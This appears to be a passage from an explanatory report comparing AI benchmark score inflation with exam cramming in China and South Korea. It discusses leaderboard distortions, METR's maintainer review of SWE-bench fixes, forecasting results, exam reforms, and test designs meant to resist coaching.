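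Much of the disagreement therefore seems to have come from unequal preparation. After equal practice, one general factor explained 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, so some of what looks like a model's special talent may be familiarity with certain tasks. However, all of these models were small (at most 14 billion parameters), and most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice. The method also ranks models by what they can do after practice, which is of limited use to someone who wants to use a model as it is.

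Hardt's essay describes another problem, which arises when a ranking combines many tasks. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and loses on a third. X has the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weaker models that beat X on the third task and lose to Y on all three. X's average rank worsens to 2, Y's stays at 1.67, and Y takes the lead, although neither X nor Y has changed.

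Unequal test conditions can have the same effect as unequal preparation. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines the tables that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published with new models in one week of September 2026. On the programming benchmark DeepSWE, Meta's model led with 75.4% and Anthropic's came last with 67.4%. But each company had tested its own model and copied many of its rivals' scores from elsewhere, often without matching the software and settings. On another benchmark, AutomationBench, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Since the same model's score can nearly double between tables, the eight-point lead on DeepSWE is weak evidence that Meta's model is better.

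### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena is a popular site that ranks models by votes from visitors, who enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site had let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

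Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every vote is honest. If 27 equally good versions are each rated with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. Meta's versions probably differed in quality, in which case part of the top version's advantage was real. But a company that submits only one version doesn't get this boost, so selective reporting distorts the rankings as well as the scores.

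The large companies also had more chances to learn what visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had together received about 30%. To measure the effect of such data, the team trained a model on different amounts of it. Increasing the data's share of the training set from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test made from similar prompts.

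Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site and had complained that its model appeared there too rarely. The paper discloses this, and anyone can check its arithmetic on the effect of picking the best score. Its data ends in April 2025, so it doesn't show how the site works now.

### Code that passes the tests

A ranking of models is enough for a customer who has already decided to buy one, but a customer deciding whether to let a model work unsupervised also needs to know how capable the model is. The best evidence of that comes from comparing benchmark results with performance on real work.

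SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problem reports from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on its fixes. The research organization METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 fixes by AI models. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

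Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The reviewers, who did not know which fixes were written by humans, accepted only 68% of the human ones. After METR adjusted for this, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

METR also estimated the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, at which each model succeeds half the time.

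| Model | According to automatic tests | According to maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The best model stays first, but GPT-5 falls from second place to joint last, probably because its code was untidy more often than the Claude models' was. METR warns that these estimates are rough, since most tasks in the benchmark take a similar amount of time. The models also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would usually get comments and try again.

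All five models are now old, and later evidence is more favorable. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models probably speed them up, although the trial's method has become unreliable because some developers decline to work without AI. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI accepted into the public code of its programming tool, Codex, up to June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models estimated these times, so the trend is more trustworthy than the number of hours.

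Here too, scores can fall on a harder benchmark while the models' ranking stays the same. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Claude Fable 5 scores 95% on SWE-bench Verified and 80% on the newer SWE-bench Pro, while Claude Opus 4.8 falls from 88.6% to 69.2%. The review calls the drop "benchmark inflation," but harder questions would lower scores even if nobody had prepared for the old ones. Benchmarks can also understate ability. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that some automatic tests reject correct solutions because the original developers wrote them to check one particular fix.

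Outside programming, *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested whether models can predict the effects of changes to a company. The ranking of 12 models on the benchmark closely matched their ranking on changes that real organizations had made, with a correlation of 0.92. In 89% of pairs, the model that scored higher on the benchmark also forecast the real changes better. However, the correlation has a wide margin of error, with a lower limit of 0.50, and the models' results on the real changes were close enough that the differences between them could have been due to chance (p = 0.07).

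### South Korea's national model evaluation

In August 2026 the South Korean government had to choose which three of four companies would keep receiving support for building a national AI model. It gave each company up to 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for experts' assessments and 25 for users' assessments. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 were for the index published by Artificial Analysis and 15 were for a government agency's test.

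*Motif Ranks First in ‘AA’ Category in Dokpamo’s Second Evaluation* (Kim, 2026) reports that the startup Motif scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, well ahead of Upstage (37), SK Telecom (35) and LG (31). The government eliminated Motif the next day. Money Today's *Second round of the extended match* reports that users' assessments decided the outcome. The gap between first and fourth place was widest among users, at 5 points, compared with 4 on benchmarks and 2.4 among experts. Motif did poorly on usability, which 49 professional users and a panel of 185 members of the public helped judge.

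The companies may not have prepared equally. Motif acknowledged buying data related to the index, while SK Telecom and LG had not bought any. Motif denied cramming and pointed out that it had also scored well in categories where the data didn't help. That defense is reasonable, since Motif came first in six of the index's nine categories, including several that resemble office or programming work.

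The users' verdict does not prove that Motif's score was inflated, because they were judging how pleasant and useful the models were in Korean, which an international index barely covers. An early version of Motif's model had garbled the national anthem, but so had Upstage's, and Upstage still advanced. The government could have tested whether the purchased data had inflated Motif's score by giving all four models new questions on the skills the index measures.

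### Questions without an answer to memorize

Forecasting is one of the better checks on whether models have improved at anything besides taking tests, because a model cannot have memorized the answer to a question about next month's news.

The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bots' average score per question relative to the professionals, where zero means the teams did equally well.

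| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), though four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The bots' decline during the first half of 2025 shows that scores can change a good deal from season to season, probably because the questions change. But the rise since then is large, and results from another test support it. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that models had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on the institute's own test.

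Developers can prepare a model for forecasting, for example by training it on old questions. That might teach it how often certain kinds of events happen and how confident to be, but those are a large part of forecasting skill, and human forecasters learn them too.

Open mathematical problems are a stronger test, because nobody knew the answer when the model started work. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Its AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. In November it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns paths along the edges of high-dimensional shapes. The researcher Sophie Huiberts considers the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimization.

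A model can still borrow a method when there is no answer to copy. Live Science reported in September 2026 that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of his unpublished work. OpenAI denies this. But even with a borrowed method, the agents would still have had to complete the proof, which takes mathematical skill.

These results show that score inflation can't fully explain AI progress. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, argued in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), citing both the forecasting results and the open problems.

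The open problems that models have solved do not show how much of the gain on any particular benchmark is real. Developers announce these successes and rarely list the problems their models fail on, so there is no success rate to compare with a benchmark score. Mathematics also suits models unusually well because a computer can check a proof, whereas a software maintainer can reject a fix that passes every test.

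## What happened when governments changed the examination

Governments have repeatedly tried to reduce cramming and narrowing by rewriting the examination. Most of these reforms changed one or two rules and left the rest of the admission system alone, so they are fairly good evidence of which rules students and schools respond to. They are much weaker evidence about learning, because governments rarely kept a comparison group.

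### Free choice of subjects in China

Chinese high school students used to choose between a science track, with physics, chemistry and biology, and a humanities track, with history, politics and geography. Critics of the gaokao complained of rote learning, excessive test preparation and unfairness, according to *Gaokao (College Entrance Exam) Current Reform and Future Development* (2025). In 2014 the government announced a reform and piloted it in Shanghai and neighboring Zhejiang province. Officials wanted students to follow their interests and to depend less on a single exam.

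Students who entered high school that year could take any three of the six subjects, along with Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language. Zhejiang added technology as a seventh option. Students could sit their chosen subjects and the foreign language twice. The score in a chosen subject now depended on the student's rank among everyone who took it in the same session, not on the number of marks.

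Rank scaling is meant to correct for differences in difficulty between subjects. If the geography paper is easier than the physics paper, a raw mark of 80 means less in geography. Kevin Prest, an analyst at the British Council, explains that scaling gives the subjects the same average. But this is only fair if the students who take each subject are equally able, and physics had a reputation for attracting the strongest students.

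Suppose 1,000 students must choose between physics and geography, and Hao ranks 500th in ability in both. Scores run from 40 to 100 in proportion to the share of other candidates a student beats.

| | Stronger candidates | Weaker candidates | Share Hao beats | Hao's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If everyone took the same subject | 499 | 500 | 50% | 70 |
| Geography | 199 | 401 | 67% | 80 |
| Physics | 300 | 99 | 25% | 55 |

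Hao would score 25 points lower in physics than in geography, even though he is equally good at both. If the 99 physics students weaker than him then switched to geography, he would come last in physics and score 40, despite knowing as much physics as before. He would then have good reason to switch too, which would leave the next-weakest student in last place. The best physics student would score 100 throughout.

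Physics enrollment did fall sharply, although estimates of the drop vary. China Daily's *Students steer clear of physics in gaokao* (2017) reported that 80,000 of Zhejiang's 290,000 candidates, about 28%, chose physics that year, as did 30% in Shanghai. An essay in The Diacritic, a publication at Yale-NUS College in Singapore, by a writer who had recently been through the new system, gives about 160,000 physics candidates in Zhejiang in 2011 and 74,000 in the November 2017 session. Caixin Global (2018) cites a far steeper drop, from about 75,000 to 12,000 in November 2016, but that figure came from social media and may cover only one of several sessions. The safest estimate is a fall of about half. Some of that fall may have had other causes, since the 2011 figure is from several years before the reform.

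At first, students could drop physics and still qualify for many university courses. According to the British Council, 54% of the courses open to Zhejiang's 2017 entrants accepted any combination of subjects. Some students therefore started science and engineering degrees without the physics they needed, and The Diacritic reports that universities had to add basic physics classes for them.

### How China brought students back to physics

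Zhejiang first tried to fix the scoring. In November 2017 it announced that it would scale physics scores as if at least 65,000 students had taken the exam, and Shanghai set a floor of 15,000 the following April. When fewer students take the exam, imaginary candidates ranked below all the real ones make up the difference. In the example, a floor of 600 would add 200 imaginary candidates to the 400 real ones and raise Hao's physics score from 55 to 70.

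Cui, Sun and Li (2019) simulated this policy in *新高考选考科目保障机制的作用* and found that a floor could partly steady the number of physics students, but they advised caution about its final effect. The policy also gave families a new rule to exploit. The Diacritic describes a mother who told her daughter, an average student, to take physics because she expected far fewer than 65,000 candidates and therefore a higher score.

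Most provinces that joined the reform later used a different structure, which *gaokao reform reflects focus on STEM* calls the "3+1+2" model. Every student takes either physics or history, plus two other subjects. Physics and history are scored with raw marks, so a physics student no longer loses points because the other physics students are strong.

Universities also began to require particular subjects. Shen (2021), a columnist for Xinmin Weekly, describes a relative's child in Zhejiang who enjoyed three years without physics, then found that most science, engineering and medical courses were closed to students who hadn't taken it. Even many chemistry departments required physics but not chemistry. According to Sixth Tone, a 2021 policy made both subjects prerequisites for most science majors. By 2025 physics with chemistry had become the preferred combination, which Caixin Global (2025)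 attributes to the university courses that the pairing opens.

The university requirements probably did more than the floor to bring students back to physics, because they changed what a student could gain from taking it. Students' interests don't seem to have mattered much in either period. They left physics when it lowered their scores and returned when universities required it. One teacher advised The Diacritic's author not to take history because the author liked the subject and preparing for the exam would spoil it.

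### A second chance at the exam

Officials hoped that letting students sit some papers twice would reduce the pressure of a single exam day. But Sixth Tone's *Pilot 'Gaokao' Reforms Only Pile On the Pressure* (2017) reports that students in Zhejiang could sit parts of the gaokao on nine days over two years. One student said the school had crammed two years of classes into one to prepare for the early sittings. Parents and teachers treated each sitting as if it were the last. Zhejiang later moved the second-year exams back by a few months.

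These complaints come from interviews with only a few people, but they are consistent with research on the English test, where a second sitting also led students to start preparing earlier. The tournament model helps explain why. Letting everyone sit twice doesn't change the number of university places, but it reduces the role of luck because a student can make up for one bad day. An extra hour of study is therefore more likely to decide the result.

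### Questions meant to defeat drilling

More recently, Chinese examiners have tried to make drilling less useful. In Xinhua's *12.9 mln Chinese take 2026 college entrance exam to chase dreams* (2026), Hu Xiangdong, who directs an educational measurement center at Central China Normal University, says the gaokao has moved away from memorized formulas toward practical problems. For example, a question might describe a farmer with a fixed length of fence and require the student to work out which function to maximize.

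This could reward understanding, but a new type of question stops being unfamiliar once tutors have seen it. Yao Nanfang, a student in Zhejiang, told Sixth Tone in 2017 that new forms of question made no difference, because anyone who did enough exercises could work out the rule for answering them. That is one student's opinion from before the latest changes, and good evidence on how tutoring has adapted is hard to find. Researchers could compare how tutored and untutored students do on the familiar and unfamiliar questions in the same paper. If the new questions work as intended, the tutored students' lead should be smaller on the unfamiliar ones.

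There is better evidence from Japan about how such questions change an exam. In 2021, Japan replaced its national university entrance test, the Center Test, with the Common Test. In *大学入学共通テストにおける物理の出題傾向の変化について* (2025), Kato, of Tohoku University, analyzed the physics exams from before and after the change. The new exams broadly followed the official guidelines, which included testing the process of scientific inquiry. But in the first three years, students had to read far more text, graphs and tables than before.

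Kato also found that results on the inquiry questions could depend heavily on whether a student's textbook happened to include the same experiment. A student who had studied it would recognize the question, while another who knew as much physics would have to work it out on the spot. In the fourth year, the examiners cut the reading and wrote inquiry questions that students could answer with what they had learned systematically from their textbooks.

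Kato analyzed the exam papers but did not measure whether students learned more physics. The analysis still points to a difficulty with the Chinese reform. Putting a problem in a real-life setting makes it longer, and examiners may end up measuring reading speed or general knowledge instead of the ability to apply physics.

### Absolute grading in South Korea

The South Korean government changed how English was graded on the CSAT, hoping to curb competition for rank and spending on tutoring. Under the old system, about 4% of candidates received the top grade in English. From the 2018 admissions year, everyone who scored at least 90 out of 100 received it. A student who could safely score 90 would have no reason to keep studying just to stay ahead of others.

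But the number of top grades now depended on how hard examiners made the paper. Officials consider it appropriate for about 7% of candidates to get the top grade. In November 2025 only 3.11% did, the lowest share since the change, according to Lee Seung-ku's *English meltdown in South Korea’s college scholastic ability test drives students back* (2025). That was also lower than the share under the old ranking system. Many students complained about a dense passage on Immanuel Kant's philosophy, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Education Ministry to review CSAT question vetting process after criticism*. The head of the institute that sets the exam resigned.

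Some students who had applied for early admission needed a particular grade to keep their place. At one high school in South Jeolla Province, none of the 74 candidates got the top grade in English. Private academies reported more inquiries, although the reform was meant to reduce demand for private classes. One parent wrote online that her daughter, who usually got the top grade in mock exams, would now need English classes as well as mathematics and science.

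The institute then set a target of 6% to 10%. The education ministry put more schoolteachers on the question-writing team, but the June 2026 mock exam was still too hard, as Song Ju-won (2026) reported in *교사 출제위원 늘려도 '불'영어…수능 영어 절대평가 9년째 난이도 '널뛰기'*. The September mock was too easy, the third-easiest English paper since the change, according to Edaily's *‘불영어’ 피하려다 ‘물영어’…9월 모평 영어 1등급 15.54%* (2026).

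| English paper | Candidates with the top grade |
|---|---|
| CSAT, November 2025 | 3.11% |
| Mock exam, June 2026 | Below the target |
| Mock exam, September 2026 | 15.54% |
| CSAT, November 2026 | 7% to 10% (estimate) |

A student ranked in the top 5% would have missed the top grade in November 2025 and received it easily the next September. Some of the variation may come from differences in who took each exam, but a five-fold change within a year is mostly due to difficulty. An absolute grade means the same thing from year to year only if the papers are equally hard. Reusing old questions would help examiners keep the difficulty constant, but students would study them in advance.

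The target also brings back some of the old system's competition between students. If examiners adjust each paper so that 6% to 10% of candidates score 90, a student still has to be in roughly the top tenth to get the best grade, though this limit is looser than a strict 4%.

### Removing the "killer questions"

South Korea's other reform concerned "killer questions," exceptionally hard problems that require knowledge or techniques not taught in school. Critics said the questions favored families who could afford tutoring. *What Makes a Killer Question Killer?* (2025) analyzed the hardest English reading questions from 2018 to 2025. They tended to cover abstract subjects such as moral dilemmas and cognitive science, and more than 30% of their words were at an advanced level (C1 or above on the European scale for language learners). The national curriculum aims for intermediate levels (B1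 and B2).

In June 2023, five months before the CSAT, President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered examiners to drop such questions. That year's exam was one of the hardest ever. Only one candidate got a perfect score, and the two top scorers were repeat takers from a well-known cram school in Seoul, according to a newspaper editorial, *Hitting new heights in private education costs* (2024). Spending on tutoring rose that year, fastest among high school students. The editorial's Korean version acknowledges that this does not prove the new policy was responsible. Still, the late change probably pushed some families toward tutors, since nobody knew what the new questions would look like.

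Removing the hardest questions did not make the exam easier, because universities still needed to tell the best candidates apart. Suppose 200 candidates for 40 places answer every other question correctly. One killer question that only 40 of them can solve will decide who gets in. Without it, all 200 are tied. Examiners can replace it with four moderately hard questions, each of which two-thirds of these candidates get right. If mistakes on one question are unrelated to mistakes on another, the number who get all four right is

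200 × (2/3)⁴ ≈ 40

No single question now looks unreasonable, but 160 candidates still miss out. Students who once had to learn an obscure technique must now avoid small mistakes on many questions, and tutors can sell practice for that too. The change may still be fairer, because students without tutors have at least studied the material at school.

### The November 2026 exam

The examiners for the November 2026 CSAT described an approach much like this. Oh Gi-yeong, who chaired the question-writing committee, said it had excluded killer questions and those that favored students with repetitive private training, as Lee Seung-ku reported in *Suneung designed to exclude 'killer questions,' as Korean section deemed easier* (2026). But with so many repeat takers, Oh said, the committee still had to separate candidates, so it spaced the questions finely by difficulty. For example, among questions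 it expected fewer than 40% of candidates to get right, it tried to spread the expected success rates evenly between 31% and 39%. Lee Bo-mi published these answers in *수능 출제위원장 "영어 난도 미세 조정…1등급 비율 안정적 예상"* (2026).

The committee also had to avoid repeating the tutoring industry's material. Oh said that the institute buys every workbook and mock exam private companies publish and checks its own questions against them. This should prevent another case like the Sunstein passage, which appeared in a tutor's mock exam, though it cannot stop tutors from teaching the usual types of question. A teacher quoted in *Suneung English section deemed easier than last year* (2026) said the English paper contained no new formats and named four questions as likely to separate the top students.

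Early estimates suggest that the examiners met their target in English. Edaily's *영어 1등급 예상 비율 7~10%…국어 1등급은 90점 이상* (2026) estimated the share of top grades at 7% to 10%. Song Ju-won's *국어 1등급컷 129~131점·수학 127~131점…영어 8% 전망* (2026) estimated it at about 8% and reported that mathematics was as hard as the year before or somewhat harder. These figures came from provisional marking on the night of the exam, so the official ones may differ.

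The Korean-language paper was easier too. The raw score needed for the top grade rose by as much as six points, according to Song Eun-a (2026) in *1등급 커트라인, 국어 90∼95점, 수학 84∼90점… 지난해보다 올라*. Analysts therefore expected mathematics to separate the strongest candidates. If they are right, making the other two papers easier will have given top students more reason to cram for mathematics.

South Korea also has a version of Zhejiang's physics problem. Science students have been switching to social studies electives, and Oh said the trend was growing. The committee studied who had registered for each elective and tried to balance the electives' difficulty. This is hard because students choose their electives months before they see the exam, and a subject can become less attractive just because strong candidates have chosen it.

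### What changed and what did not

Students and families responded quickly when a reform changed their chances of admission. In Zhejiang, physics enrollment roughly halved in the first class under the new rules, and later requirements made the subject popular again. Teaching methods seem to have changed much less, which is consistent with the classroom studies of washback. Sun Rong, a high school principal in Zhejiang, told Sixth Tone that the reform had not changed how teachers taught.

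None of these reforms created more places at leading universities or reduced the advantages of attending one. When a reform made one way to reach a higher rank less useful, families therefore had a reason to look for another, as they did when China restricted tutoring. Liu Haifeng, an education researcher at Xiamen University, told Sixth Tone that it was hard to ease the burden on students while scores remained decisive.

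The reforms could still be worthwhile. A physics exam with less unnecessary reading is a better test of physics, and students who can combine history with biology have a choice they lacked before. But these cases do not support the hope that a better exam will by itself end cramming.

How much students would have crammed without the reforms is harder to estimate. China introduced the new gaokao in different provinces at different times, which would otherwise let researchers compare students under the old and new rules. But several provinces delayed the change because they had seen the physics problem elsewhere, so early and late provinces may differ in other ways.

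### When a harder benchmark replaces an old one

AI developers also adapt when the test changes. Their models usually score lower at first on a harder benchmark, as they did on SWE-bench Pro, and developers then work to raise the score. Scores in the audited American school district also started lower on a new test and then rose, though students had improved mainly on that test. A new benchmark may similarly give a more accurate reading at first, before developers have time to prepare for it.

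AI developers can probably adapt to a new test format faster than schools can. A teacher may need a year or more to prepare a class for it, while a developer can buy or generate thousands of practice tasks and use them in the next round of training.

Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report, much as Zhejiang's students could avoid physics. A developer whose model is weak at a new benchmark may leave it out of the release report and feature another. Universities brought students back to physics by requiring it, and large customers could likewise insist on results from a common set of tests, including ones a developer would rather leave out.

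When Korean examiners make the CSAT harder, they have to stay within the school curriculum, so they separate the best candidates by ever finer distinctions on material that all of them have studied. Benchmark designers have no such limit and can make a test harder by setting problems that require skills no earlier model had.

Models reached full marks in gaokao mathematics by 2026, even though the exam had shifted toward unfamiliar problems. They may have learned to apply mathematics more flexibly, or the problems may have been less unfamiliar to models trained on a vast number of others. Researchers could investigate this by testing models only on question types that first appeared in that year's paper, before anyone had published practice material for them.

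## Tests designed to withstand preparation

Coaching would be much less useful if examiners used new kinds of questions every year. But that would make results harder to compare from year to year, and students who didn't know what to study might give up. Economists and testing researchers have proposed several designs to deal with these problems, and most have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

### Should examiners announce what they will test?

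Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares students preparing for a test to drivers deciding whether to speed. The police cannot watch every road. If they keep their patrols secret, drivers run a small risk of a fine everywhere. If they announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed on the other roads. A small risk everywhere may deter nobody, and in that case announcing the patrols is better because drivers slow down on at least a few roads.

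Suppose a course has 100 topics, the test covers 20, and students earn a reward of 10 for each tested topic they know. If examiners keep the 20 topics secret, each topic has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so knowing it is worth 2 on average. A student who finds learning easy, and needs a reward of only 1.5 per topic to justify the effort, learns all 100, while one who finds it harder and needs 3 learns none. If examiners announce the 20 topics, each of those is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing, so both students learn exactly those 20.

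| | Topics learned at a cost of 1.5 each | Topics learned at a cost of 3 each |
|---|---|---|
| Tested topics secret | 100 | 0 |
| Tested topics announced | 20 | 20 |

Lazear concludes that examiners should announce the exact requirements when students find learning difficult. The choice is harder in a mixed class. If 10 of 30 students learn more easily than the rest, the class learns 1,000 topics in total when the requirements are secret and only 600 when they are announced. But when they are secret, the other 20 students learn nothing, which a school might find unacceptable.

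A larger reward or a longer test could make this choice unnecessary. If the reward were 16, each secret topic would be worth 3.2, and both students would learn everything. A test of 40 topics at the original reward would have the same effect, since each topic would be worth 4.

The example assumes that every topic is equally hard to learn. In practice the first few topics are usually easier, so even a struggling student would probably learn something for a secret test. It also assumes that students cannot guess what will be tested. New York's state tests covered some standards so often, and others so rarely, that the state had in effect announced much of the content.

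### New questions every time, with pay by rank

To compare two years' results, examiners need to know which paper was harder, and they usually find out by including some of the same questions in both. But if teachers have coached students on the repeated questions, examiners will mistake the resulting gains for a general improvement.

Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, suggest using two tests. One decides teachers' bonuses, and its questions and formats change completely each time. The other has no stakes and repeats enough questions to track progress over the years. The first test doesn't need to be comparable between years, because the bonus depends only on how students rank:

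1. The education authority compares each student with all the others who started the year at the same level in a similar classroom.
2. At the end of the year, every student takes the new test.
3. Each student receives a percentile rank within their comparison group.
4. The authority adds up the percentiles of each teacher's students.
5. Teachers receive a base salary plus a bonus in proportion to that total.

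For example, a teacher whose three students beat 50%, 80% and 30% of their comparison groups has a total of 1.6. At $1,000 per point, the bonus is $1,600. If the test had been harder and everyone had scored 20 marks lower, the ranks and the bonus would have been the same.

Each percentile is the share of contests that the teacher wins against teachers of similar students. A teacher can therefore gain as much by helping a weak student overtake similar students as by helping a strong one do so. Barlevy and Neal prove that, under their assumptions, the right bonus leads teachers to put the best amount of effort into every student. This tournament is less wasteful than one between candidates for a fixed number of university places, because students benefit when all teachers work harder.

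The comparison groups have to be fair. If one teacher's students have private tutors and another's do not, the first teacher may get credit for the tutors' work. Barlevy and Neal also acknowledge that their scheme does nothing to prevent cheating, and that it gives teachers no reason to encourage creativity or curiosity if the test cannot rank students on those qualities.

*Pay by Design* reports a randomized trial of the bonus formula in 216 schools in western China. Teachers paid by percentile achieved better results than those paid by their class's average score or average gain, and students across the class improved. The trial compared ways of calculating the bonus, so it supports the ranking rule but does not show that changing the questions prevents coaching.

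The gaokao already has part of this design, since it ranks candidates and uses new questions each year, but its format changes much less.

### Audit questions inside the test

Earlier audit studies compared a high-stakes test with a separate one, but a suitable second test is often unavailable, and students may not try hard on it. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) proposes putting the audit questions inside the high-stakes test.

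Some audit questions would cover important material the test usually leaves out, and others would present familiar material in an unfamiliar way. For example, if every question about right triangles has a whole-number answer, an audit question could give students a calculator and ask for a length that is not a whole number. Students who had only memorized common triples such as 3, 4 and 5 would probably get it wrong.

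Suppose students answer 60% of the ordinary questions and 55% of the audit questions correctly in a test's first year. Three years later, they answer 80% and 60%. The ordinary score has risen by 20 points and the audit score by 5, which suggests that most of the improvement was specific to the ordinary questions.

If examiners had added the audit questions only at the end of those three years, they would have seen a 20-point gap without knowing how much of it was there from the start. They could still compare schools. A school with a 20-point gap probably has more inflation than one with an 8-point gap, provided that the audit questions would be equally difficult for both without coaching.

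Koretz and Béguin describe five versions of the design, which differ mainly in when the audit questions enter the test.

| When examiners add audit questions | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| In the first year, with the same questions each time | They can compare audit and ordinary questions before coaching begins | Teachers may come to recognize the audit questions |
| In the first year, with several sets that take turns | Teachers find them harder to predict | Examiners must guess which patterns teachers will exploit |
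| After two or more years | Examiners can target patterns that teachers are already exploiting | They have no comparison from before coaching began |
| In the first year and again later | It combines the advantages above | It takes up more of the test |
| At any time, after a trial with students elsewhere | Students who have not prepared for the test provide the comparison | It costs more, and those students may not try hard |

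All five versions require examiners to decide what the score is supposed to mean. A poor result on an unfamiliar triangle question counts against the score if people care whether students can use the Pythagorean theorem, but not if they only care whether students can answer the usual kind of question.

### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation on New York's mathematics tests in the fourth, seventh and eighth grades. They already knew that scores were inflated. In three years, the average score on the state's eighth-grade test had risen nearly seven times as much as the state's average on NAEP, the federal test with no stakes, over about the same period. State officials had publicly called the results misleading and promised less predictable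 tests.

The first trial placed audit questions in a separate test that the state was using to try out new material. The second placed them in the real test, but the state allowed at most four per student. The third used questions the state itself had added on standards it had never tested before.

The researchers had no results from before teachers started coaching, so they compared groups of students. They were most interested in students who had scored up to three points below the "proficient" mark the year before. Teachers have a strong reason to coach these students, because a small gain would improve the school's published results. If the audit worked, these students should have shown the largest gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions.

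In the fourth grade, the gap was larger for students near the mark than for others in all seven samples that were reliable enough to use, and each difference was unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also tended to be larger for students from poor families, but less consistently. Students near the mark could have struggled with unfamiliar questions for some other reason, but the same result in seven samples is quite good evidence that the audit detected coaching.

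Results in the other grades were weaker. In the seventh grade, most sets of audit questions were barely harder than the ordinary ones. The researchers had made only small changes to many of the questions, so that a difference in results would not simply reflect harder mathematics. Those changes may have been too small for the questions to work as an audit.

The trials suggest that audit questions can help find schools or groups with unusually inflated scores. The questions are not nearly precise enough to correct an individual's score, since a student who answers four of them can only score 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Few authorities have tried to develop the method further. In a 2020 blog post quoted by the Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz complained that such proposals "have not affected practice."

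### Surveys that give each student part of the questions

NAEP resists preparation in a different way. It tests only a sample of students, and each answers only part of a large set of questions. Researchers combine the answers to estimate how well students in a state or the whole country are doing.

Suppose a survey has 200 questions and each student answers 40. The survey can cover five times as much of the domain as a 40-question test without taking students any longer. If a teacher learned 20 of the questions, a student would see about four of them, whereas 20 leaked questions would make up half of an ordinary 40-question test.

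A school also has little to gain from preparing students for such a survey, because most of them may not take part and the survey produces no individual scores that could affect a student's future. Koretz and Béguin note that teachers rarely prepare students for NAEP.

For the same reason, a survey of this kind cannot replace the gaokao or the CSAT. Universities need a score for each candidate, and candidates would want to answer the same questions as their rivals. The survey could run alongside these exams to show whether students overall are learning more, although students' low effort would still be a problem.

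Experts disagree about how closely gains on the survey should match gains on the high-stakes test. In 2001, a panel advising NAEP's governing board concluded that any improvement on NAEP should confirm an improvement on a state's own test, because the two tests differ in format and difficulty. Koretz and Béguin object that an audit should detect gains that disappear when the format changes. Under the panel's rule, a state could cite a one-point rise on NAEP as confirmation of a 30-point rise on its own test.

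If a government started rewarding schools for NAEP results, teachers would have a reason to prepare students for the test, and it would lose much of its value as an audit. According to a chapter in *Educational Measurement* (2026), evidence from low-stakes conditions is not enough to justify using a test to hold schools accountable.

### Private, renewed and generated benchmarks

Developers learn even more from a public benchmark than students learn from an announced list of tested topics, because developers can read the questions themselves. AI evaluators can limit what developers learn in three main ways.

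The simplest way to protect a test from preparation is to keep its questions private. This prevents them from entering training data by accident, but when a model runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every question an evaluator sends, so the evaluator has to trust the developer not to use them. Private questions are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

Evaluators can reduce leaks by sampling questions, as the national surveys do. With 5,000 private questions, they could give each new model a random 500. A developer who kept those 500 would have seen only about a tenth of the next model's test. However, scores would be less precise. If a model would answer 80% of the full set correctly, its score would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so small differences between models would mean little.

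A second method is to renew the questions regularly. Dynabench, for example, keeps adding questions that people have written to make current models fail. When the questions change, evaluators, like examiners, cannot tell from a lower score alone whether the model is worse or the questions are harder. Evaluators can check by running last year's models on this year's questions, as long as those models are still available. Schools cannot make the same comparison with last year's students, because the students have changed since then.

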